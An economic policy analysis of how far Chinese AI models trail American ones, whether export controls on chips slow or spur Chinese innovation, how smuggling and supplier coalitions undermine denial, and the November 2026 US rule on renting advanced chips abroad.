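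A follower that sells a year-old capability at a thirteenth of its original price has therefore only matched the average price decline. Even a bigger discount may be ordinary, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, initially by 75-fold a year. The leader's models get cheaper at the same time, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The best available score also keeps rising, which the price of an old score does not measure.

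The price can also fall for reasons other than better methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, and attributes it to competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms. A company can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit. The price of using a model also reveals little about what it cost to train.

### How far Chinese models trail in December 2026

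A more direct measure is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates this for models whose weights anyone can download, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best of them on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

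Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. These three figures suggest that the gap is narrowing, but they measure the lag at its smallest. After release, the lag grows by a day each day until the developer releases a better model. If a developer releases a model every four months and is 64 days behind each time, its average lag is about 125 days.

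That is close to other recent estimates. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

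The gap between models is less stable when measured in test points than in months. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its Intelligence Index when the model became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that this put it ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

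All these numbers depend on how the lag is measured. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to compare the follower with the next model above it, the next one below, or a smooth trend. Raschka uses the first model to match or exceed the follower's score, which tends to make the lag look short. American companies may also have reached the same level earlier with models they had not released.

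The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open models can also become more useful while the lag stays about the same. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding that American companies sell.

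On the best available evidence, China is about three to seven months behind the best released American models. It reaches a given level of capability soon after the leader does, but has not matched the leader's best. These measures don't cover scale of use, where long answers are a particular handicap for a country short of chips because they use more computing power. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows that the model generated 150 million tokens during testing, against a median of 87 million.

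### Efficiency or distillation

The lag is smaller than the difference in spending would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. If effective compute at the frontier grows almost twelvefold a year, a 93-day lag corresponds to a 1.9-fold gap and a seven-month lag to a 4.2-fold gap. If other Chinese developers face a similar tenfold shortage, something else makes up the remaining factor of 2.4 to 5.

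Chinese developers may be making up for limited compute through better methods or through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to gather answers for this purpose. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, the leader could widen the gap by making its models' answers harder to collect, but if they rely on their own methods, it can do little except restrict chips further.

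The October 2026 Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes an apparent test of whether Chinese models depend on distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences against it, Chinese developers went two months without an impressive release, which many people took as proof that they depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the lull. The commentary treats it as the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and cites Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came mainly from its original design.

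K3.1 Pro counts against the strongest version of that claim. But it is a further-trained version of K3, as Franzen explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), and a stronger model's answers are most useful during further training. Moonshot could in principle have used answers collected before the defences improved, or found ways around them. A developer can also combine original design with distillation, so evidence of original design does not rule out distillation.

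A better test would be how fast the gap widens once copying stops. In the earlier example of Gan's model, the leader gained 10 points a month, and the follower kept pace by gaining 4 from its own research and 6 from copying. Another follower might gain 9 from its own research and 1 from copying. The two look identical as long as both can copy. If the leader cuts off access to its models, the first follower falls another 6 points behind each month and the second only 1.

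To run this test on China, analysts would need to follow several generations of Chinese models after access to the leader's models became harder, including at least one trained from the start without those models' outputs. They would also have to account for changes in chip supply, or they might attribute the effects of a new shortage to the loss of access. An American company that kept its best model for internal use would create similar conditions, since outsiders could not query the model to distil it.

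Researchers could also measure efficiency directly. An independent laboratory could train a model with a Chinese developer's published methods, using only text written before the leader's models existed, and compare its performance with that of a standard design trained with the same compute. Any advantage would have to come from the methods. If it were much smaller than the factor of 2.4 to 5, distillation, unreported chips and a greater concentration of compute on a few models would become more likely explanations for the rest.

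## Whether denial makes the rival innovate faster

If better methods account for part of China's small lag, denial may have driven Chinese developers to find them. One detailed study of American export controls finds that Chinese firms did much more research after losing access to American goods, while another finds that such a loss sets Chinese technology back. These findings can both be right, because a firm that loses a source of foreign knowledge may do more research and still progress more slowly.

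### Chinese firms after the 2007 controls

In June 2007 the United States introduced the China Military Catch-All Rule. It required exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The draft had listed 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after public comments and a review.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped goods. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any difference that opened up after 2007 is the effect of the controls.

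Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost American supply. The affected firms also spent 49.1 percent more on research, applied for 41.3 percent more patents and had 30.4 percent more active inventors. Patent applications rose by 65.1 percent in technologies related to the controlled goods and by 41.6 percent in other technologies, which suggests that firms did more than try to reproduce the missing inputs.

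The affected firms' Chinese suppliers responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361 percent, from about one a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11, but their other applications did not clearly increase. This fits the Cournot example, in which a full substitute became valuable only after denial. The estimated increase may be too high because Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records for 2014. A company that had developed a substitute by then was more likely to appear in those records than one that had tried and failed.

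The main result is firmer. Before 2007, research and patenting showed no sign of diverging between the two groups of importers. Patents granted rose along with applications, so the firms were probably not just copying foreign inventions. But when Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the rise in patenting remained statistically significant and the rise in research spending did not. Officials had also chosen the controlled goods mainly for their military uses, and Beijing may have been promoting research on the same goods for the same reason, which could also explain the increases. Private firms drove the response, which makes that explanation less likely.

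The affected firms did not clearly benefit from their extra research. Their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the firms' productivity rose.

### How much knowledge comes with trade

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, built a model of world trade with 17 major economies and 23 sectors. Export controls affect technology in two ways in this model. They change the size of firms' markets, and so the reward for research, and they reduce the knowledge that countries gain by trading. A sector's technology grows each year by

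the sum, over all sources, of *ε* × *η*^ν × *N*

A source is any sector in any country, including the learner's own. *N* is the number of new ideas that the source produces, *η* is its share of the learner's purchases, and *ε* covers everything else that affects how easily its ideas spread. The exponent *ν* is the elasticity of diffusion. If a source's share of purchases rises by 1 percent, the knowledge gained from it rises by *ν* percent.

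Ma and colleagues estimated *ν* by using patent citations as a record of who had learned from whom. Because learning from a country may itself increase trade with it, they used changes in trade that had outside causes, such as improvements in aircraft, which helped some pairs of countries and some types of goods more than others. Their estimates for all industries together run from about 0.3 to 0.5. Halving a source's share of purchases cuts the knowledge gained from it by 19 percent at their preferred value of 0.307, and by 30 percent at the upper value of 0.507.

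They then simulated American export controls as a 30 percent tax on exports to China in six sectors with both military and civilian uses. The table gives the percentage changes they found.

| Sector | Chinese research | Chinese technology | American research | American technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Electrical equipment | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
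| Rubber and plastics | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Chemicals | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Machinery | +0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Other transport equipment | +7.2 | +0.8 | −4.2 | −0.8 |

Chinese research clearly rises in three of the six sectors, but Chinese technology improves in only one. Research and technology both fall in computers and electronics, the sector closest to AI chips, perhaps because Chinese electronics makers lose American components they need to compete.

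Real income falls by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the United States. If Chinese firms could not adjust their research, China would lose 0.42 percent, so their response recovers only about 7 percent of the loss. With a tax of 100 percent, China loses 0.82 percent and the United States loses 0.05 percent.

A simplified version with two identical countries and costless trade shows why technology can decline in both. Each country gets half its knowledge from the other, so both draw on the same pool of research. With illustrative values, a 1 percent export tax raises research in the target country by 1.3 percent but lowers it by 1.7 percent in the country imposing the tax, whose firms have lost part of their market. The shared pool shrinks, so technology falls by 0.18 percent in both countries. If knowledge did not cross borders, each country would depend on its own research, and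 the same tax would improve the target's technology. The finding that controls hold China back therefore depends on the assumption that knowledge travels with trade.

In their revised paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) checked the model against American export controls on China and again concluded that the controls slow progress in both countries. The predicted fall in American research is hard to find in company data. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence of harm. But a fall of about 1 percent would be difficult to detect at companies whose sales were booming for other reasons.

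In the model, if Washington cared only about American income, its best policy would be to subsidise computer and electronics exports to China by 65 percent, because a larger market would encourage American research. American income would rise by 3.95 percent and China's by 6.49 percent. The direction of this result makes sense, but its size is hard to believe because it requires American research in that sector to grow almost fivefold. If Washington also wanted to make China poorer, its best policy would be export taxes high enough to stop the trade.

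### When more research means slower progress

The two studies measure different things. Research spending measures effort and patents reflect some of what it produced, but catching up depends on the technology a country ends up with. The same difference appears in the opposite case, when China opened to trade. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, Chinese sectors that faced more import competition between 1996 and 2007 did less research than others but improved their technology faster. Separate studies of Chinese firms have found both effects.

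Putting the first study's numbers into the second study's equation shows when extra effort is enough. Suppose Chinese firms buy half of some type of good abroad and half at home. Denial cuts their imports by 55.4 percent, they replace the lost imports with Chinese goods, and Chinese research produces 49.1 percent more ideas. The table gives the resulting pace of progress, with the pace before denial set at 100. The last column gives the pace if imports stopped altogether and research still produced 49.1 percent more ideas.

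| New ideas produced abroad | Imports fall by 55.4 percent | Imports stop |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in China | 124 | 92 |
| Three times as many | 101 | 46 |
| Ten times as many | 86 | 17 |

A partial cut speeds up China's innovation if foreigners produce fewer than about 3.2 times as many new ideas as China, and slows it down if they produce more. (With the higher elasticity of 0.507, the threshold is 2.6.) The example assumes that 50% more spending yields 50% more ideas, which favors China. It also assumes that firms learn from foreigners only by buying from them, which works against China and matters most in the last column.

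Denial is thus most likely to backfire in fields where the follower already does a large share of the world's research. China is probably closer to that position in AI methods than in making the most advanced chips.

### From the goods of 2007 to AI chips

The largest groups of goods controlled in 2007 were electrical and industrial machinery. Liu and colleagues found 1,321 Chinese manufacturers that sold to the affected firms and worked in the same industries as the controlled goods. By contrast, very few companies can make leading-edge AI chips, and they depend on machines that China cannot buy. The 2007 rule was also looser, since it applied to military uses and let some approved Chinese firms keep buying. Chinese firms therefore had a better chance of replacing the goods they lost in 2007 than they have of replacing AI chips.

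Other differences make a strong response more likely today. Firms that already had patents increased their patenting more after 2007, and China's AI developers and chip designers have far more research experience than a typical importer had then. They can also adapt by improving their software, which many manufacturers could not do.

Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, apply the 2007 findings to current policy and warn that restrictions can spur the breakthroughs they are meant to stop. This warning goes beyond the evidence, which is a count of patents and doesn't show that any of them was a breakthrough. The study is good evidence that denial makes private firms try harder, but weak evidence that they will succeed with AI chips.

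The model's estimate of lost knowledge doesn't carry over easily to AI either. A developer can read a paper or download an AI model without buying anything from its creators. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found that Chinese innovators replicate novel foreign patents nearly as fast as American innovators do, even in areas under strict export controls. The model therefore probably overstates how much knowledge China's AI researchers lose when they cannot buy American chips. Its estimate may be more accurate for chip factories, which get much of their know-how with the machines they buy.

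Direct evidence exists on trade in chips and chipmaking machines, but not on innovation. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared controlled goods going to China with the same goods going elsewhere and with uncontrolled goods in the same supply chain. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent, about the drop that an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would have caused. That tax is far lower than the 30 percent tax in the trade model. But the trade data combine advanced chips with ordinary ones, so exports of the best chips can fall almost to zero while the average falls only modestly.

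Meanwhile, other countries sold China 66 percent more of the chipmaking equipment that the United States had restricted. The European Union's sales rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, while Taiwan's fell by 38 percent. Some Chinese firms were buying early because they expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own controls, as both did in 2023.

This differs from 2007, when other foreign suppliers failed to fill the gap. A Chinese chipmaker that installs a new Dutch machine keeps learning from foreign technology and has less reason to try an unproven Chinese one. Controls that let some equipment through may therefore cause neither the loss of knowledge that supporters of denial hope for nor the burst of research that critics fear. Firms that expect those gaps to close still have a reason to prepare.

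Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production. The share rose sharply during 2023, probably because factories planned years earlier were opening. Their figures don't separate generations of chips, so the figures cannot show whether the controls held back China's production of the advanced chips needed for AI.

### Learning to use less of a scarce input

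In 2010, during a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its export restrictions on rare earths, a group of elements used in magnets, electronics and catalysts. Prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. The case reverses the usual roles, because China controlled the input and many of the countries it restricted were ahead of it in technology.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found a surge of patents outside China for ways to reduce or avoid the use of rare earths. Exports also rose in industries that depended heavily on rare earths. For each standard deviation of additional exposure, an industry's exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster between 2010 and 2018 than between 2002 and 2009, which adds up to about 3 percent over eight years. The same industries in China had no such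 gain. Unlike the study of the 2007 controls, this one shows that firms sold more as well as patented more.

The explanation is how hard the input is to replace. Suppose it makes up 1 percent of a product's cost and its price rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, firms switch to other inputs and its share of cost falls to 0.1 percent, so they have little reason to invent ways to use less of it. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms have to keep buying it and its share rises to 3.1 percent, so using less of it saves them more. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in many industries. In their model, China gains a great deal from the restrictions while technology stays fixed, but new methods eventually remove nearly all of the other countries' losses.

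Compute is also hard to replace, so the same incentive should push Chinese developers towards methods that need less of it. The rare earth shortage is the best historical support for a strong efficiency response, but it differs from the AI case in three ways. The shortage affected everyone outside China, including companies such as Toyota and Philips, while the chip controls fall mainly on one country. Buyers could still get rare earths at a high price, and they needed only small amounts, whereas compute is one of an AI developer's largest costs. Chinese manufacturers with cheap rare earths had little use for methods that saved them, but American AI developers can use compute-saving methods too.

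### Protection and the ability to learn

Denial gives a follower's producers a protected home market, as the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–1815 did in the French Empire by disrupting British trade with some regions more than others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that mechanised cotton spinning expanded more in the better-protected regions. Regions that gained more spinning capacity this way also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, though not later. In earlier versions of the paper, Juhász (2014) reported that France and Belgium still had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries without wartime protection, and Juhász (2015) found that spinning firms in the better-protected regions became more productive.

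This is good evidence that even temporary protection can establish an industry, and a protected market may do the same for Chinese chip makers. But French spinners were adopting a known technique, and the study compares regions within the empire, so it does not show that France caught up with Britain. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Juhász cautioned against using the result to argue for protection today, and said such arguments work only for countries behind the technological frontier. On that view, protection could help China more in making chips, where it is well behind, than in designing AI models, where it is close.

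The Soviet Union had a large protected market and a strong motive to replace Western technology, yet it stayed behind. In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) point out that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the technology gap did not close. They blame Soviet organisation more than the controls. The Soviet Union bought or stole finished products without the skills needed to build on them, and its secretive research institutes shared little with industry.

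Merton argues in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that Soviet industry absorbed what it bought poorly. For example, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand. A 1986 CIA report put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind American ones and said that export controls, coordinated by the Western coalition CoCom, were only "possibly" a cause. Merton warns that there is little hard evidence on what the Cold War controls achieved.

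The Soviet record shows that scarcity alone does not produce innovation, but it is much weaker evidence of how denial affects a country that learns well. Levin and colleagues judged in 2023 that China used American technology better than the Soviet Union had but had similar organisational problems, including weak links between universities and companies. China's AI developers have since stayed within months of American ones, which suggests that those problems matter less in AI than the comparison implied. A country that makes good use of foreign technology has more to lose when the supply stops, but it is also better able to develop its own.

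## Whether denial can be enforced, and at what cost

In practice a government can only forbid sales, whereas most of the models so far let the leader directly choose how strict denial is. An AI chip passes through server makers, cloud companies and dealers, often in several countries, and any of them can profit by supplying the follower. How much compute the follower loses depends on how well the leader can police these companies and on whether other states that make the input also refuse to sell it.

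### The inspection game

Game theorists study policing with the inspection game, in which a dealer decides whether to smuggle a shipment and an inspector decides whether to check it. The dealer earns *g* if a smuggled shipment gets through and loses *f* if an inspector finds it. Each check costs the government *c*, and each smuggled shipment that gets through does harm *h*. If inspectors checked everything, nobody would smuggle and the checks would waste money. If they checked nothing, everybody would smuggle. In equilibrium both sides therefore randomise, with

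share of shipments checked = *g* / (*g* + *f*)

share of shipments smuggled = *c* / *h*

Suppose a dealer earns $1 million on a smuggled server and loses $3 million if caught, while a check costs $10,000 and the government values stopping a server at $200,000. Inspectors then check 25 percent of shipments, and 5 percent of shipments contain a smuggled server. At these rates, the dealer expects no profit from smuggling, and the expected benefit of a check equals its cost.

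A heavier penalty does not reduce smuggling in this model. If the penalty rises to $9 million, inspectors need to check only 10 percent of shipments, and they cut back until smuggling returns to 5 percent. Higher black-market profits lead to more checks and the same amount of smuggling. To reduce smuggling, the government has to make checks cheaper or give more weight to the harm smuggling causes.

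All this assumes that the agency can check as often as it needs to. If it has the staff to check only 10 percent of shipments, a dealer facing the $3 million penalty expects to gain $600,000 on each one and smuggles every time. Heavier penalties do help such an agency, because a penalty above $9 million would stop the smuggling without any extra checks.

The American agency seems closer to this second case. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites officials who say Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days, but uncovering its illegal purchases may take years. It also quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who said the government had shown "the ability to do one update per year" to its rules.

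### When the seller is the inspector

Washington leaves much of the checking to the companies that sell the chips, which know their customers better than officials do but also earn money from the sales. Suppose a seller would earn 40 from a customer that has a 30 percent chance of passing the chips to China. The seller refuses only if it expects to lose more than 133 for each diverted sale. If the government can punish only sellers that knew of the diversion, and can prove this in one case out of five, the penalty has to exceed 667. Such a rule also gives sellers a reason to avoid learning what their customers do with the chips.

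On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang had strong reasons to deny it, so his testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it is no evidence of the scale. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and Huang gave no number (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

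Megaspeed's history shows that a seller may need to know little about a buyer. Three weeks after the October 2023 rule that required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which sellers could ship without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

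Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is probably true, since a manufacturer loses track of a server once a customer resells it. Nvidia has developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggled chips. If it works, it lowers the cost of inspection, which is the change that reduces smuggling in the basic inspection game.

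The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The seller's incentives suggest that the companies need either that oversight or much larger penalties. A government that imposes neither is choosing weaker denial than its rules describe.

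### The supplier states' dilemma

The leader rarely controls every source of an input. Suppose two states could each supply the follower. A state earns 5 if it is the only seller and 2 if both sell. If at least one sells, each state also suffers a loss of security. The table gives one state's payoff for three sizes of that loss.

| Loss of security | Both refuse | It sells alone | It refuses alone | Both sell |
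|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | −3 | −8 | −6 |

If the loss is 3, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by selling no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if both refused. If the loss is 8, a state is willing to refuse as long as it trusts the other to refuse too, as in the stag hunt. A state whose loss is only 1 would rather everybody sold, so it has no reason of its own to join a coalition.

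Suppliers in the prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they face the same choice every year and one secret sale would end the coalition for good. Each supplier keeps refusing to sell if it values a payoff next year at 67 percent or more of the same payoff this year. If a secret sale would go unnoticed for five years, that threshold rises to 92 percent. Intelligence about who is selling therefore helps hold a coalition together, much as monitoring did in the models of a pause.

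The two suppliers may also see the danger differently. Suppose the leader's loss is 8 and its ally's is 1. The ally sells in any case, and the leader then sells too, because −6 is better than −8. To persuade the ally to stop, the leader has to offer it at least 4, and would pay up to 6. The leader would do better to threaten the ally with a penalty of more than 4, since it loses nothing if the ally gives in. But if the follower threatens to penalise the ally by 3 for refusing to sell, the ally needs 7 to refuse, and the leader would rather give up than pay that much.

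### What held CoCom together

The longest test of such a coalition was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on lists of technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes conditions that suited the task. The members controlled most of the advanced technology and belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union. At most 10 percent of their trade was with the Warsaw Pact, and each decision applied to all of them at once. In the supplier game, selling under these conditions brings a large loss of security and a small profit. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members kept to a narrow list of militarily significant goods.

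CoCom's export controls weakened as members asked for exceptions, which reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States asked for them too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. As American requests grew, other members made more of their own.

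The most notorious violation closely followed the logic of the dilemma. Japan's Toshiba Machine had refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then supplied equipment that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Washington, frustrated by poor enforcement, also applied its own export rules to allied firms, which caused political crises inside the alliance. Threatening allies therefore harms the leader too when the allies resist or resent giving in.

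It is hard to say how much these leaks hurt the West. The Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. But the official who ran the department's export controls had put the lead in 1978 at only 2–5 years and credited the controls with part of that lead. The two estimates can't both be right, and both came from a department with an interest in strict controls.

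Conditions are worse for a coalition against China than they were for the one against the Soviet Union. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so refusing to sell to it costs them far more. The Netherlands and Germany also face no direct military threat from China. The United States negotiates with each supplier separately, and Chinese firms have stockpiled chips and machines in the months between the announcement of American controls and allied ones. In return for cooperation, the Biden administration gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to send some controlled technology to their own factories in China. The supplier game predicts concessions of this kind, but these let some of the restricted technology into China.

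*Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that today's controls, like CoCom's, will weaken as the list of restricted goods grows. The supplier game helps explain why. When Washington adds a product that its allies sell in bulk and regard as harmless, their position for that product moves towards the top row of the table. The opposite is true of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because no other state can take the sales that the Netherlands gives up. A leader that wants its coalition to last should therefore restrict only a short list of products that few states can make.

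### How much compute China gets by each route

China can buy chips legally, make its own, smuggle them or rent them abroad. No estimate covers all four routes, and the existing ones differ in date, method and unit.

CSIS used industry data to project that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States. Of China's total, 2.69 million would be chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, and 1.9 million would be Huawei's. The projection leaves out smuggled and rented chips. It may also overstate legal purchases, because it includes expected deliveries of Nvidia's H20 chip, which first Washington and then Beijing interrupted during 2025.

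By this count, the largest source of Chinese compute was legal purchases, which Washington had deliberately allowed. Without them, the American advantage in numbers would have been about 7.5-fold instead of threefold. If effective compute at the frontier grows almost twelvefold a year, China would have lagged by about ten months instead of five to six. The calculation treats all chips as equally good and leaves out the extra smuggling and renting that Chinese companies would have done if they could not buy. Even so, a leader that wants stricter denial might gain more by changing its own licensing policy than by chasing smugglers.

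The best recent estimate of smuggling comes from Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who estimated in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use, had been smuggled. They compared the chips leaving factories with those installed in data centres outside China, and found far fewer installed than had left.

Public trade statistics offer a partial check on enforcement. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that trade could be in ordinary servers, which are legal. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which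 suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues find about $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

This is strong evidence of large-scale diversion but weaker evidence for the exact total. The 1.5-gigawatt figure relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and that outsiders cannot easily check. The trade figures also miss chips that leave through the United States, which Nanos and colleagues think is the largest source. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites an earlier investigation by journalists that found $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips. The later estimate is much larger, partly because more time had passed and partly because trade statistics include shipments that reporters never see.

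Assuming each restricted chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 of them. That is about a sixth of CSIS's total for China, but restricted chips are much faster. If each did the work of five H20s, they would match 3.75 million H20s, about twice as many as CSIS expected China to buy.

Smuggling on this scale helps China most in matching the leader's best model. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one leading developer. It puts the largest American training runs at the time at about 100,000 chips, a scale China could have reached even with far fewer chips overall. CSIS expects this to stop working by 2030, when a single model may need millions. Smuggling helps China less in matching the leader's scale of use, since by Patel's estimate OpenAI alone had more capacity than the smuggled chips provided.

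No published total of comparable quality exists for rented chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives one indication of the trade's size. It reports that the research firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after Washington restricted rentals in November 2026.

| Route | Estimate for China | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 2.69 million weakened Nvidia chips, end of 2025 | CSIS, projection from industry data |
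| Domestic production | 1.9 million Huawei chips, end of 2025 | CSIS, projection from industry data |
| Smuggling | Over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, by December 2026 | Nanos and colleagues, chips shipped compared with chips installed |
| Rental abroad | No total; $12.58 billion of business delayed or cancelled | AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis |

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

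Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this trade. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, which makes it harder for sellers to benefit from not knowing who will use the chips.

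The official text makes the rule effective on publication, 19 November 2026, although some early coverage said that it took effect as soon as the bureau announced it, a few days earlier. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, but new arrangements get no grace period. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive and that the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

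Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that operate as one, so a Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of many separate sites. That would be of little use for training one very large model, which needs closely connected chips, but it would be enough for most research experiments and for running many copies of a finished model. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train at home and run their models overseas.

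Other gaps depend on enforcement. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model. Officials will also judge licence applications case by case, so the rule's strictness will depend on their decisions. Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule also leaves a Chinese company free to build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

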